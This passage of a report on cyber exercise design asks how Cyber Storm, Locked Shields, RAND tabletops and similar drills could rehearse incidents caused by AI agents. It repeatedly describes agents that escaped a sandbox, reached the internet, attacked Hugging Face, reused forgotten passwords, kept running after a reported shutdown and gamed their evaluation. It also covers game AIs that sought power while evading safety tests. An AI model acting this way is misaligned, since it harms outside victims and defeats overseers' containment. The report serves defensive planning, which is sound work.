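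Scripts have an advantage in simulating behavior that nobody understands. A human red team with orders to win would never stop all at once for no clear reason, as many of the agents in the Hugging Face attack did. A planner can write such a halt into the events list and watch whether players wrongly credit their latest countermeasure for it.

Without live systems, the control cell also usually has to take a player's word that all the stolen passwords have been replaced. OpenAI's staff reported a complete shutdown in July while one version of the model was still running. An exercise could reproduce this if the control cell kept a list of every password and machine that the agents could still use. If players replaced 13 of 14 passwords, they would then face an event that began with the fourteenth. This would take little bookkeeping and would make the attacker's actions depend on what players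 did, without a live opponent.

### An attack that is waiting to be found

CISA (2020) and CISA (2022) both describe Cyber Storm as simulating the "discovery" of an attack and the response to it. The planners want players to find the attack, because otherwise they can't practice responding. In 2024, however, some organizations had not discovered a cloud-related incident by the end of the exercise. CISA mentions this only as one possible reason why players made so few calls to cloud companies.

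In an AI agent exercise, these organizations would supply some of the most valuable results, since the Australian government never noticed the Medicare breach on its own. Evaluators should record how long each organization took to recognize its problem and which ones never did, and publish the figures without naming companies. If companies are named, they will have a reason to send their best people for three days, and they will learn little about how they would perform in an ordinary week.

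Three days of live play is also too short to simulate a problem that takes weeks to surface. Planners could send players a few minor alerts during the month before, but they would have to label these as exercise messages so that nobody mistakes them for real ones, and the label would make players suspicious. A less realistic but safer option is to open the exercise with a folder of old alerts, most of them harmless, and let the players work out whether any mattered.

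The end of an exercise needs as much thought as the beginning. Federal players in the 2024 exercise never saw the Unified Coordination Group fully at work, yet an AI agent incident would raise hard questions at that stage because it is unclear which agency would lead. CISA could hold a separate tabletop exercise a few weeks after live play, starting from the situation the players left.

### Exercising a plan that does not exist yet

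For Cyber Storm IX, CISA used only the policies and legal powers in force at the time and left out reporting rules it was still writing. This keeps the exercise realistic, but it also means Cyber Storm can test only the parts of a response to AI agent incidents that the government already has in place.

In 2010, the government used Cyber Storm III as the main test of its newly written National Cyber Incident Response Plan, then revised the plan based on the results. A plan for AI agent incidents could be developed the same way. Officials would draft it, try it in small tabletop exercises with the AI developers, and then test it with hundreds of organizations to find out which parts they misunderstand.

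## Locked Shields and exercises with live attackers

The attackers in Cyber Storm could not respond to a good defense, but in a live-fire exercise, an attacker who finds one route closed can look for another. The largest such exercise is Locked Shields, which the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) runs every year. *Learning from Cybersecurity Exercises* (Ottis, 2024) traces the series back to a 2008 exercise between Estonia and Sweden. Ottis has helped organize the series throughout.

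### Defending Berylia

In the Locked Shields scenario, Crimsonia attacks the power grid, communications and military systems of Berylia. Both are fictional island countries in the northern Atlantic. Each blue team plays a rapid reaction team that has come to help Berylia, and defends its own copy of the same network. In 2018 each copy had 140 machines and 1,425 services that the organizers monitored, according to Pihelgas (2019), in *Design and Implementation of an Availability Scoring System for Cyber Defence Exercises*. Most of the machines are virtual and run on a cyber range, but some parts of the power, water and air defense systems are physical devices. The blue teams usually connect remotely from their own countries.

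The organizers work in four teams:

- The red team attacks on Crimsonia's behalf.
- The green team builds and maintains the network.
- The yellow team follows the overall situation and grades the blue teams' reports.
- The white team runs the exercise and handles the legal and media tasks. Some of its members play ordinary users, who log in, try to work, and complain when something is broken.

The red team sometimes asks one of those users to open an infected file. The user always does so, because the organizers assume that somebody will fall for a trick. Mäses, Maennel and Brilingaitė, who have years of experience helping to organize Locked Shields, describe this practice in *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises* (2022).

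Blue teams traditionally get a day to learn their network, followed by two days of attacks. They may not attack anyone or disconnect their systems from the network. Ottis explains that they have to defend while providing services.

Each team also needs lawyers and press officers. The lawyers must answer questions about the scenario that have a deadline and no straightforward answer. The press officers post on simulated social media and may have to give live interviews. Once in every attack phase, the team writes a situation report for its superiors and another report on the attackers. Specialists search evidence files for traces of the intruders. All of this competes with the attack for the team's attention, so a team leader trying to save a power station may be late with a report about it.

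### How teams win and lose points

Mäses and colleagues and Pihelgas describe the main scoring categories. Technical tasks usually make up 65 to 75 percent of the total.

| Category | How the score changes | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | A team loses points when a required service fails a check | Software |
| Usability | A team loses more points the longer a user's complaint stays open | People playing users |
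| Attacks | A team loses points for each successful attack | Red team |
| Forensics | A team earns points for correct answers about the evidence | Mostly software |
| Reporting | A team earns points for accurate, timely reports | Yellow team |
| Legal and media | A team earns points for its legal answers and press work | White team |

Uptime, which combines availability and usability, counts as much as attacks in the scoring, so a team gains little by taking its systems offline to protect them. The red team usually goes after secrets and data first and leaves attacks on availability until the end, so the blue teams themselves cause most of the lost uptime.

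Pihelgas published the formula used to score availability in the 2018 exercise. A service earned W^U points, where W was its weight and U was the share of the time that it worked. A service with a weight of 1,000 that worked 90 percent of the time earned 1,000^0.9, or about 500 points, half of what it would have earned with full uptime.

Suppose a blue team finds signs of an intruder on an online shop with that weight. It can take the shop offline for an hour and rebuild it, or leave it running and hunt for the intruder. The exercise has 16 hours of play, so an hour offline lowers U to 0.9375 and the score to about 649, a loss of 351 points. Suppose also that the team loses 200 points, an invented figure, for each successful attack on the shop. Leaving the shop running then loses fewer points than rebuilding it if the red team succeeds once, but more if it succeeds twice. A second hour offline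 would lose only another 228 points, so a team that is already behind has less reason to hurry.

In 2021 the organizers replaced this curve with an S-shaped one. They reasoned that users tolerate a short outage, then quickly lose patience, and eventually hardly care whether a broken service works 5 or 10 percent of the time. A brief shutdown should therefore be penalized less than under the old formula.

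Real teams face the same choice. For *Evaluating Blue Team TTPs Against Cyber Threats*, Tammsoo (2026) interviewed seven people from four of the 18 teams in the 2024 exercise. One team sandboxed its web applications, and the attackers could not bring the web servers down. But the team spent less effort repairing the applications, which left them open to defacement and data leaks. Another team used a filter so strict that it blocked legitimate connections, and lost usability points, but still won the exercise. The interviews took place nine months afterwards, so they are better evidence of what went wrong than of how much each mistake mattered.

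Some teams have also tried to fool the scoring software, either with dummy programs that answer its checks or by replacing broken websites with static copies. A team that could recognize the scoring server could let it in and block everyone else. To prevent this, the server in 2018 changed its public addresses every 5 to 10 minutes and imitated an ordinary web browser. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also preoccupied with how a scoring program would judge them, and people designing exercises for AI agent incidents should expect that human players may be too.

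### The 2025 and 2026 editions

CCDCOE changed the scoring again in 2025. Its *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025) describes the new system as "rewarding collaboration and resilience" but does not explain how teams earn points for either.

Organizers have struggled to reward cooperation before. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Opportunities and Challenges of Military Cyber Exercises*, Max Smeets and Brita Achberger recall that early editions offered extra points for helping other teams, but the organizers found cooperation hard to measure and hard to fit into a competition. In 2021 they withheld the general ranking to play down the rivalry, but most teams posted their totals in the chat.

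If the 2025 scoring system works, it would suit AI agent incidents better than the old one. Hugging Face and OpenAI each held half the evidence for days, and a system that mostly counts uptime and break-ins would not have penalized either of them for that. Organizers could avoid the measurement problem by rewarding one narrow act, such as sending another team a warning that turns out to be correct.

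The 2026 attacks took place on April 22 and 23, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026), which lists the joint team of Latvia and Singapore as the winner. Over 4,000 people from 41 nations took part, in 16 teams. The organizers added an election system to the networks that teams had to defend. Kovacs (2026) notes in *Locked Shields 2026* that the first edition, in 2010, had 60 people from four nations.

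The often-repeated figure of 8,000 attacks comes from the organizers. CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026) gives approximately 8,000 over two days, but it was published on the opening day, so the figure was a plan or an estimate rather than a count. The figure also hardly changes from year to year. Ottis gives about 8,000 for 2024, when 18 teams played, and The Stack's *Finland wins NATO cyber exercise Locked Shields* (2022) reported 8,000 for 24 teams. If all three figures were accurate, attacks per team would have risen from about 330 in 2022 to 500 in 2026. It is safer to treat 8,000 as a rough indication of scale, especially as CCDCOE does not define what it counts as one attack. Even so, 500 attacks in 16 hours would mean about one every two minutes for each team.

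After the exercise, a CCDCOE representative told the defense publication Janes that large language models were a "massive force multiplier" for both attackers and defenders. *Ukraine takes part in Locked Shields 2026 NATO cyber exercise* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that the representative called this the most novel lesson from a cyber perspective and said it had not existed in its current form even a year earlier. CCDCOE's director, Tõnis Saar, also said that AI was changing both attack and defense.

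Neither said that AI agents had attacked the blue teams on their own. A force multiplier is a tool that makes people more effective, and a red team member who writes an attack with a language model is still a person pursuing a planned objective. The known uses by defenders are similarly modest. In 2024, a member of the winning team used a language model to write quick replies to complaining users. A community post by the software company Dynatrace describes a research team that has used Locked Shields to test AI agents that sort alerts.

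### How far the red team adapts

The red team belongs to the organizers and follows a campaign plan that they prepare in advance, with objectives it should reach at set times. According to Ottis, it can use any type of attack to reach these objectives. Mäses and colleagues report that members attend workshops beforehand to bring their skills to a similar level and synchronize their attacks. The University of Tartu (2026) reports that 16 teams played a preliminary run in March 2026, a month before the main event, which may have let the organizers try out parts of the plan.

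Fairness is a major reason for all this preparation. The organizers rank the blue teams, and the ranking would mean little if the red team attacked some of them much harder than others. *Timely Feedback in Unstructured Cybersecurity Exercises* (2017) describes a smaller exercise with 40 participants, modeled on Locked Shields, in which the red team followed a predefined scenario "to equally load the Blue teams".

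In practice the load is never equal. Mäses and colleagues call equal treatment "impossible" because some attackers are more experienced and can carry out more sophisticated attacks, but the organizers see this difference as a flaw to reduce. According to Tammsoo, some attacks are automated, while human operators carry out the complex ones. Automation makes teams easier to compare, though the attacks are less likely to surprise them.

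A human red team in Locked Shields therefore adapts its methods but not its goals. If a blue team closes a hole, the attackers can try another, but they probably can't abandon the objective, wait three weeks, or switch to an easier-looking target. The agents in the July attack had no exercise timetable and chose their own target. Defenders who have learned to expect attacks on availability last might also be surprised by an agent that brings down a server by accident, as OpenAI's agents did with Artifactory on July 4.

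An organizer who wanted the attackers to adapt more would have to give up some of the competition. The organizer could let the red team choose its own targets for the last few hours and leave those hours out of the ranking. The organizer could also drop the ranking and give each blue team its own attackers, but this would take many more skilled people.

### Real networks and weakened defenders

In its 1997 exercise Eligible Receiver, the US Department of Defense had a red team attack real military networks instead of a closed one, without warning the people who defended them. Such a test can show whether anybody notices an attack. Locked Shields can't show this because every blue team knows the day the attack will begin, which is a serious gap for anyone rehearsing a case like the Medicare breach.

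Red teams are limited in what they can do on real networks because they must not break anything that people depend on. In about 2013, the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, reported that red teams consistently got into the networks but seldom had permission to disrupt them. Some of the specialist organizations that defend military networks also did not take part, which made it harder to judge what the attacks would have done.

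A company could still borrow the method on a small scale by asking a few trusted people to behave like a stray AI agent on its systems. They could, for example, leave notes in a shared storage service and use passwords they find there, while the company measures how many days pass before someone asks about it. Using a real agent would be reckless, because nobody could guarantee that it would stay on the company's systems.

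The UK's Defence Cyber Marvel keeps the attack on a closed range but runs longer than Locked Shields. The 2026 exercise lasted from February 9 to 13 and involved more than 2,500 people from 29 countries, with its control center in Singapore. Garside (2026) explains in *Elastic on Defence Cyber Marvel 2026* that up to 40 blue teams defended deployed military systems against several red teams. The score covered availability, attack detection, incident reporting and system restoration. Scoring detection would also be useful in exercises for AI agent incidents, because the first mistake is often failing to notice the incident.

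Garside's company, Elastic, supplied the defenders' security software, but the exercise used a weakened version that could only raise alerts, not block anything. One detection feature was turned off because it would have found most of the red teams' hidden programs. The defenders got the full version only near the end, after the attackers had gained a strong foothold. Garside attributes these limits to the software's effectiveness. As a vendor, he has an interest in saying so, but the reasoning is sound because blue teams can't practice responding to an intrusion if the software prevents it.

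Organizers who weaken the defense can't learn whether it would have held. Locked Shields has a milder form of this problem, since its simulated users open every infected file. Organizers of an exercise for AI agent incidents could deliberately leave a way in if they wanted to practice containment, but not if they wanted to find out how an agent would get in.

### What a live attack shows

On a live network, defenders' mistakes have consequences that nobody has to script. In the 2024 exercise, one team had prepared a program to block attacks that came through users' computers, but nobody ran it because of a misunderstanding within the team, and the attacks got through. A scriptwriter would probably not have thought of this mistake, and a player in a tabletop exercise would have reported in good faith that the program was running.

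The same is true of forgotten access. Old passwords still work on a live network, so controllers don't have to keep track of them. The red team took over one of that team's Linux machines, but a defender took it back through a session that was still open. At OpenAI on July 19, forgotten access helped the agents rather than the defenders.

A live exercise also makes players deal with the disruption that containment causes. Stopping OpenAI's test on June 27 would presumably have delayed somebody's work. In a tabletop exercise, a player can shut down a service just by saying so, but in Locked Shields, a team that does this loses points and gets complaints from users.

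However, Locked Shields forbids blue teams to disconnect their systems, which would be poor training for AI agent incidents. Hugging Face and OpenAI both relied on cutting connections in July, and players who have spent years keeping everything connected might hesitate to do the same. The organizers would only have to lift the ban, because the scoring system already penalizes downtime. They could then measure how long each team waits before disconnecting.

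### What lies outside the network

The Locked Shields range contains few bystanders, whereas the real incidents harmed outsiders, such as Hugging Face and the people whose systems ran the malicious package from Anthropic's model. A blue team in the exercise protects its own network and rarely has to consider whether something on that network is attacking someone else's.

The organizers could add an unfamiliar party to the exercise without building much. Parts of the blue teams' networks already connect to each other, and neighboring teams have to cooperate to keep electricity flowing. An attack could reach one team through a neighbor's machines while the neighbor's screens show nothing unusual. The team under attack would then have to decide whether its neighbor is an attacker or a victim, and call them.

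The exercise also has no one to play the AI developer. Blue teams know that Crimsonia is behind the attacks, and no outside company holds records that would explain them. But the organizers keep logs of the red team's activity, and they could give some of these to a separate team that plays the developer, without telling it which blue team they concern. This would divide the evidence as it was divided between OpenAI and Hugging Face, using real data instead of invented documents.

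Suppliers take part in Locked Shields mainly by helping to design and run the environment. More than 100 industry partners did so in 2026, including Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. In an exercise for AI agent incidents, suppliers would be more useful playing themselves. A supplier could then refuse a request, as the commercial AI models did with Hugging Face's attack logs, or take a day to answer.

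A realistic timescale is harder to add to an exercise. Smeets and Achberger point out that military cyber exercises rarely last more than a few days, whereas an intruder may install a backdoor and not use it until many months later. Two days of constant attack train people for the weekend of July 11 but not for the two months before it, when the only visible signs were a few odd files in a storage service.

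The exercise network is not completely closed. In 2018, each of the five machines that ran the scoring software was also connected to the ordinary internet. That was reasonable when the attackers were people who had agreed to the rules. OpenAI's sandbox was also supposed to be closed, but its agents still reached the internet. Before letting an AI agent attack on such a range, organizers would have to find every such connection and assume that the agent will look for them.

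## Who or what plays a misbehaving AI agent

Cyber Storm represents its attackers with a list of events, and Locked Shields uses skilled people. Organizers of an exercise about AI agents could also put a real AI model on a closed network and let it act. The choice matters more than it would in an exercise about a criminal gang. Most players already know roughly how a gang behaves, but few have dealt with an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, so they are likely to take their idea of one from the exercise.

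### A script

The research organization RAND has used a script to rehearse something close to loss of control. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a tabletop exercise called Robot Insurgency, which began in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 players took the parts of the US president's senior national security officials.

In the first half, players learned that someone had attacked vehicles, drones, robots and water and power systems, and that 26 people had died in Los Angeles. Nobody could say who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, an expert told them that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack, were spreading through networks worldwide and had begun to take over factories. No one seems to have played the agents. They existed only in the briefings, did not communicate, and had no known motives.

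The players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed. If China had launched the attack, they would consider it an act of war and want to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI agent had done it, they would want China's quick help in locking down networks. They could not do both, so they looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating suspicious data centers.

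In all four runs, players wanted to counterattack once they knew about the agents, but they weren't sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. They also wanted to know the agents' goals and how to communicate with them. Many pointed out that most AI experts work for private companies, so the government might need those companies' help to analyze an unfamiliar model.

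RAND's players wanted a detailed response plan written before the next crisis. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* quotes Peter Huang, who attended a different simulation and doubted that anyone could write a plan that covers every threat.

The RAND runs are limited evidence of what a real government would do. Analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled 33 of the 50 seats, and only seven went to current or former top officials. But the format takes little enough time to repeat with better-placed players. Girven, who works on the RAND program, counts 52 runs of its nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time, or about 27 hours per run for all players combined.

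This script's main weakness is that it tells the players who or what was behind the attack. They received the answer a week after it, close to the nine days that attribution took in the Hugging Face case. But Hugging Face and OpenAI had to compare evidence to find the answer, while RAND's players only had to wait for the next briefing. Players who asked about the agents' motives also had nothing to study. Planners could fix this by including a few of the agents' logs and notes, some of them misleading.

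A script can also describe an attacker's ability without making participants defend against it. In April 2026, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), 14 technology executives discussed an adversary whose AI attacks adapted faster than human defenders could respond. They spent half a day identifying AI tools that could help the defenders, but did not test their suggestions against an attack. Their companies included Microsoft, OpenAI and CrowdStrike, which sell such tools.

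### A person in the role

In a tabletop exercise by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, one person plays the AI while others play governments, AI companies and the AI safety community. The AI player draws the AI's goals from a range that includes goals its developers would approve of, goals they would not, and mixtures of the two. This is a useful safeguard, because a player who can choose the goals freely may just make the AI hostile.

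A participant in two of these games reported very different results. In one, a cautious US government led an international agreement to pause AI development, and the humans won easily. In the other, China was the cautious power but had too little leverage to make others agree, and the AIs won easily. The AI in the second game sought power but kept to certain ethical limits. The AI companies missed its power-seeking because their safety tests mainly covered flagrant misbehavior, which this AI would have avoided.

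A good role-player has a goal and can see what the others are checking, so they can find gaps like this one that a script's author did not think of. However, the role-player's beliefs about AI can also decide the result. The AIs in the game gained influence partly by persuading people who relied on their advice, and the participant was unsure whether real AIs would be as persuasive. The game also begins about nine months before AI far exceeds human abilities, so players rehearse loss of control rather than an incident like the one in July.

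The method would also work for smaller incidents, such as the one with the grocery chains' stock-ordering agent. The control cell could give the person playing that agent these instructions:

- Keep the shelves full. You are not hostile to anyone and do not mind if people switch you off.
- Use any password or file you come across if it helps with an order.
- You know only what appears in your own tools. You don't know that anyone is investigating.
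- If someone tells you to stop, stop. Your other copies have not heard the order and will continue.
- Before each move, write down your reason in one sentence.

After the exercise, evaluators could learn how far off the defenders were by comparing those reasons with the motives the defenders reported to their superiors.

A person playing a misbehaving AI agent will tend to act too sensibly. People play one character with one plan, while OpenAI's roughly 1,200 agents in July pursued many lines of attack at once. Rolling dice for odd moves can help, since the player can't then leave them out just for seeming foolish. Suppose each copy of an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying some odd move, such as publishing a password on a public website. Among 1,200 independent copies, the chance that at least one tries it is 1 − 0.999^1,200, or about 70 percent. Real copies are not independent, because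 they share a model and may read each other's notes, so the figure is only a rough guide.

Role-play costs little more than using a script, but the role-player must know how AI agents behave. Many people with this knowledge work for AI developers and might hesitate to portray their employer's product at its worst. Results are also hard to compare, since another player with the same instructions may act very differently.

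### A real model on a closed network

Military exercises have begun to use real AI models, though not to play agents that exceed their instructions. Organizers of Cyber Flag, a US exercise, expanded their use of AI to imitate the fictional adversary, according to U.S. Cyber Command's *USCYBERCOM conducts annual Cyber Flag exercise, gathers military cyber leaders* (2026). The exercise ran from July 13, 2026, the day Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents, to July 31, and involved more than 600 people from over 20 nations. The attackers it imitated were people with AI tools. Logan Reyes, who led the opposing force, said his team used AI to better imitate malicious actors who use it themselves.

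NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn organizes Crossed Swords, an exercise that trains people in offensive as well as defensive operations. In its first experiment with AI, described in *Exercise Crossed Swords* (Dall and Hladky, 2025), participants in the 2025 exercise planned an operation without AI and then again with it, using freely downloadable models on the organizers' own server. The models produced in seconds what would have taken people hours, but spotting the errors and gaps took expertise.

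The 2026 Crossed Swords exercise went much further, bringing AI agents and OpenAI's Daybreak program into training for offensive operations (Kovacs, 2026, *NATO's Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training*). Daybreak gives selected defenders access to OpenAI's advanced cyber models. The exercise ran from November 2 to 6 and had more than 250 participants from over 40 countries (Teige, 2026, *AI Enters NATO's Cyber Drill*). OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* says participants built, deployed and evaluated the agents and worked alongside them as operators, with an emphasis on human oversight. OpenAI gives no results, so it is unclear how well the agents attacked or whether any of them went beyond their orders.

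The participants probably learned a lot about supervising agents. An operator who has watched an agent misread an instruction on a training network will be quicker to suspect a misreading on a real one. But an agent that attacks on its operator's instructions is working as intended, and for the defenders it is a fast addition to the red team.

To rehearse an AI agent incident with a real model, organizers need the model to overstep without being told to, and they can't count on that. If an agent exceeds its instructions in 5 percent of runs and 16 teams each face their own copy, the chance that no team sees any misbehavior is 0.95^16, or about 44 percent. Organizers who had spent a year preparing would be tempted to tell the agent to misbehave, but that would make it an ordinary attacker. They could instead give it a legitimate task, block the obvious way to complete it, and run it many times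 in advance to learn how often it oversteps.

The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 wargame about an Arctic crisis, which the institute ran with NATO defense attachés to test whether an AI system could credibly play a hostile state. Such a system is meant to produce actions that reflect a unified national strategy, so it would be a poor model of the agents in July, whose central coordinators all stopped at about the same moment while other agents carried on.

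The hardest part of using a real model is containing it. OpenAI's July evaluation tested a real model on a network that should have been closed. An exercise built the same way would need staff whose only job is to watch the agent, and a way to cut its power or connections without relying on the exercise network. Organizers would probably also need help from the developer, which has an interest in making its model look good.

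The price of running the model is harder to estimate. OpenAI reports that NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens, the units of text that models process, in a month of real defensive work. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI gives NATO access to advanced cyber defense models* quotes Dylan Browne, the head of NATO's communications agency, as saying that NATO will study its usage and the economics of the models as it expands their use.

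Organizers could avoid much of the risk by recording an agent in a sealed laboratory and releasing its logs to players on a schedule. The players would see real behavior, including dull stretches in which the agent tries the same thing forty times. Like a script, a recording can't react to the players, but it would suit an exercise in which their main job is to work out what has already happened.

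### How an AI agent differs from a human attacker

The case for special exercises depends on how much an AI agent differs from the attacker that cyber exercises assume. One supposed difference is that an agent's goal may be odd or unclear. The July attack supports this, since Hugging Face and METR reached different conclusions about the motive even after the attack ended. Responders often don't know what a human intruder wants at first either, but they can guess from decades of cases, most of which point to motives such as money or espionage. They have only a handful of cases involving AI agents.

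Agents also run as many copies. The agents in July divided up tasks and shared what they found, so a defender who captured one would have learned what it was doing, but not necessarily what the others would try next. Computer worms have copied themselves across networks for decades, but copies of a simple worm do much the same thing, so a defender can predict what the rest will do by analyzing one.

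The owner of a misbehaving AI agent may also be one of the responders, as OpenAI was in July. This creates a conflict of interest that does not arise when the attacker is a criminal gang. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on the team's tabletops in Germany, the Netherlands and France, which show how such a conflict might affect a response. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members after criminals had carried out large-scale cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer their own government had funded. The players could not assess the model independently and had to rely on what the developer chose to reveal. They also knew that acting against the company would mean admitting that the government had failed.

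The criminals in that scenario used FlowGPT as a tool, so it was not an AI agent incident, but a government would depend on the developer in the same way if an agent had acted on its own. In the second half, players faced a competing model that had few safety limits and that anyone could download, so they lost the leverage they had over FlowGPT's developer. The claim that the owner will help respond therefore holds for models that a company runs itself, and planners who always include a cooperative developer will miss the harder case of a downloadable model.

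Even a willing developer may be hard to work with. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, examined what AI developers publish about their safety arrangements. They found nobody named as having the authority to pause or restrict an AI system, or as responsible for incident reporting. The companies may well have such people. An exercise with a real developer could test this quickly by having another player phone the company and ask for them.

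Defenders may also rely on the same model that is attacking them, since NATO, the EU's cyber agency and several national agencies already use OpenAI's models for defense. In late July, OpenAI stopped all use of the main model involved in its incident. If a government had been using that model to search its logs, it would have lost that tool when OpenAI stopped the attacker. Planners can add this problem to almost any exercise by announcing on the second morning that the defenders' AI tool is unavailable because its developer has shut the model down.

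The last supposed difference, that nobody can arrest or deter an AI agent, matters more to prosecutors and diplomats than to the technicians trying to stop the attack. Arrest rarely helps in the first days of an ordinary cyberattack either, and many ransomware gangs work from countries that will not extradite them. RAND's players asked for ways to deter other states from taking advantage of the crisis, and for rules of engagement for the agents. The agents in July went to great lengths to avoid disqualification for cheating, so they did respond to an expected penalty. Threats of punishment can also influence the company that runs an agent.

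### What insider-threat and supply-chain scenarios already cover

Many organizations already rehearse insider threats, in which an employee or contractor misuses legitimate access. An agent inside its own developer's network fits this pattern well because it has a valid account and work-related reasons to be there, and its activity looks normal until someone asks why it needs a particular file. An employee who borrows a colleague's password to finish a job on time is a better match than a spy, who would try harder to hide.

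Supply-chain scenarios, in which a supplier's product becomes the way into its customers' systems, cover other parts of the problem. The supplier is a source of the trouble, but its help is also needed. Customers have to share information and may have to switch off something their business depends on. The misbehaving stock-ordering agent would fit into such an exercise with few changes.

A company could adapt an insider-threat tabletop exercise it already has. An agent's account would replace the employee, and players would request the agent's records from its developer instead of interviewing the employee. After the players suspend the account, a second copy of the agent would appear under another account. These changes might take a planner a few days, and the company would not need an AI model, a closed network or a role-player.

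Neither type of scenario fits what happened to Hugging Face. The agents had no legitimate access to its internal systems, and OpenAI was its customer rather than its supplier. The Australian government was in a similar position when an agent it had not bought or authorized got into the Medicare portal. For victims like these, an ordinary intrusion exercise is a better starting point, as long as a separate team plays the developer.

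## Events that move faster than people can decide

Organizers have to decide how fast time passes in the exercise. They can run it in real time, speed the clock up, stop it while people talk, or skip ahead by days. This choice determines whether players face consequences for deciding slowly.

### Clocks that wait for the players

According to FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, the scenario stays constant in a basic tabletop exercise while players discuss it. In a more advanced one, new messages change the scenario, but the facilitator usually introduces problems one at a time. The standard tabletop template, HSEEP's *Situation Manual* (2020), opens each phase with an update on recent events. Groups discuss it and then report to the whole room.

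Suppose the first phase ends at 10:00 in the scenario and the second begins at 14:00. One group agrees on a shutdown in five minutes and another argues for an hour, but both get the same update at 14:00, so the second group's delay has no consequences in the exercise. According to *AgentBnB* (2025), which describes a browser-based tabletop exercise, fixed scripts also weaken players' sense of urgency.

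Exercise software can make delay even harder to notice. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (2026) describes a platform on which completing a step can trigger the next event, so the exercise adapts to each team's pace. This is good for beginners, but it means the attack slows down when the team does. If the team misses the step, the exercise can stall, whereas a real attack would continue.

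Military wargamers have struggled with time for decades. *Wargaming Strategic Linkage* (2019), a study from the US research organization CNA, describes several methods:

- Under common time, everyone plays on one clock, either real or accelerated, so that an hour of play might stand for two hours.
- With telescoping time, the clock slows when players move from broad strategy to a single battle, then speeds up again.
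- In a time jump, the organizers skip days or weeks.
- In a stop-action game, they freeze one group until another catches up.

Stopping or speeding up the game clock doesn't shorten a meeting, because people still talk in real time. Only real-time play measures how long a decision takes. A stopped clock leaves out the time spent in discussion, and an accelerated one exaggerates it. If an hour of play stands for four hours, a sensible half-hour discussion takes up two hours of the attack.

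Few organizers could play a whole incident in real time. The agents at OpenAI posted their first note 69 days before the two companies compared evidence, so even an exercise that spent one hour on each day would take 69 hours. Organizers could instead play the hours after an alert in real time and skip the quiet weeks.

A time jump can hold players to orders they would have changed. Major General Link of the US Air Force used to describe a large game in which his side ended the day by ordering more air strikes on certain enemy positions. Before the players returned, the controllers jumped ahead several weeks. The enemy had changed its route to the friendly capital, but the controllers kept the aircraft bombing the empty positions because those were the last orders. The CNA study gives this as an example of a badly managed time jump, but the same kind of jump could test a written rule. For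 example, players might order staff to disconnect any machine that scans the network. The controllers would apply the order literally for two simulated weeks and then tell the players which machines staff had disconnected.

### What six hours of delay cost

Stopping the clock during an exercise can hide how far an incident spreads while people respond. A simple model with illustrative numbers can estimate that spread. The response time R is the total number of hours people need to detect a problem, convene, decide and act. If the number of affected systems doubles every T hours, a delay of R hours multiplies it by 2^(R/T).

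Suppose people need an hour and a half to notice an alarm and confirm that something is wrong, two hours to gather the right colleagues, two more to decide, and half an hour to carry out the decision. The total response time, R, is then 6 hours. If the number of affected systems doubles every hour (T = 1 hour), 10 systems become 640 in that time. An automatic stop that works within 10 minutes would limit the growth to a factor of 2^(1/6), or about 1.12, leaving about 11 systems affected.

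In a tabletop exercise, the players already know about the problem and are in one room, so detecting it and convening take no time. Even if the facilitator ran a clock for the remaining steps, the number would grow by a factor of 5.7 instead of 64, and with the clock stopped it would not grow at all.

Pre-authorization, permission given in advance to take a drastic step when a stated condition is met, shortens R in a different way. The person on duty still has to confirm the problem and act, but doesn't have to convene anyone or wait for a decision. R falls to 2 hours, and 10 systems become 40. In this example, the permission alone prevents 600 of the 629 extra cases that a fully automatic stop would prevent.

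Six hours is a realistic figure for R. On July 19, OpenAI's responders began stopping test runs about five and a half hours after the alert. The UK's AI Security Institute responded faster, ending a cyber evaluation and isolating the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers on July 28, according to *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review.

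Hourly doubling is less realistic, at least so far. At Hugging Face, the number of agent actions fell by about half on the second day, and any attacker eventually runs out of weak machines. Planners should treat hourly doubling as a stress test and repeat the calculation with slower growth. If affected systems double once a day, a six-hour delay increases their number by only about 19 percent. The model also starts when an alarm is raised, but in the Medicare case the Australian government had no alarm for months.

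A fast response can be wrong too. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025), which applies a safety engineering method to AI, classifies a safe action taken too early, too late or in the wrong order as one way to lose control. Evaluators should therefore record whether a team disconnected an agent, when it did so, and what the team did before that.

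### When an automatic stop is worth a false alarm

An automatic stop will sometimes halt harmless work. Let p be the chance that an alarm is true, C the cost of a needless stop, and L the harm that waiting for people to check would add if the alarm is true. Stopping at once costs C when the alarm is false, so its expected cost is (1 − p)C. Waiting costs L when the alarm is true, so its expected cost is pL. If the alarm is true, the stop has to happen either way, so its own cost cancels out. Stopping at once is better when

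pL > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(C + L).

The table compares the six-hour response with the 10-minute stop, starting from 10 affected systems. It assumes that each affected system costs $1,000 to clean up and that a needless stop costs $100,000.

| Doubling time | Affected after 6 hours | Affected after 10 minutes | Stop at once if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 40,960 | 13 | 0.2% |
| 1 hour | 640 | 11 | 14% |
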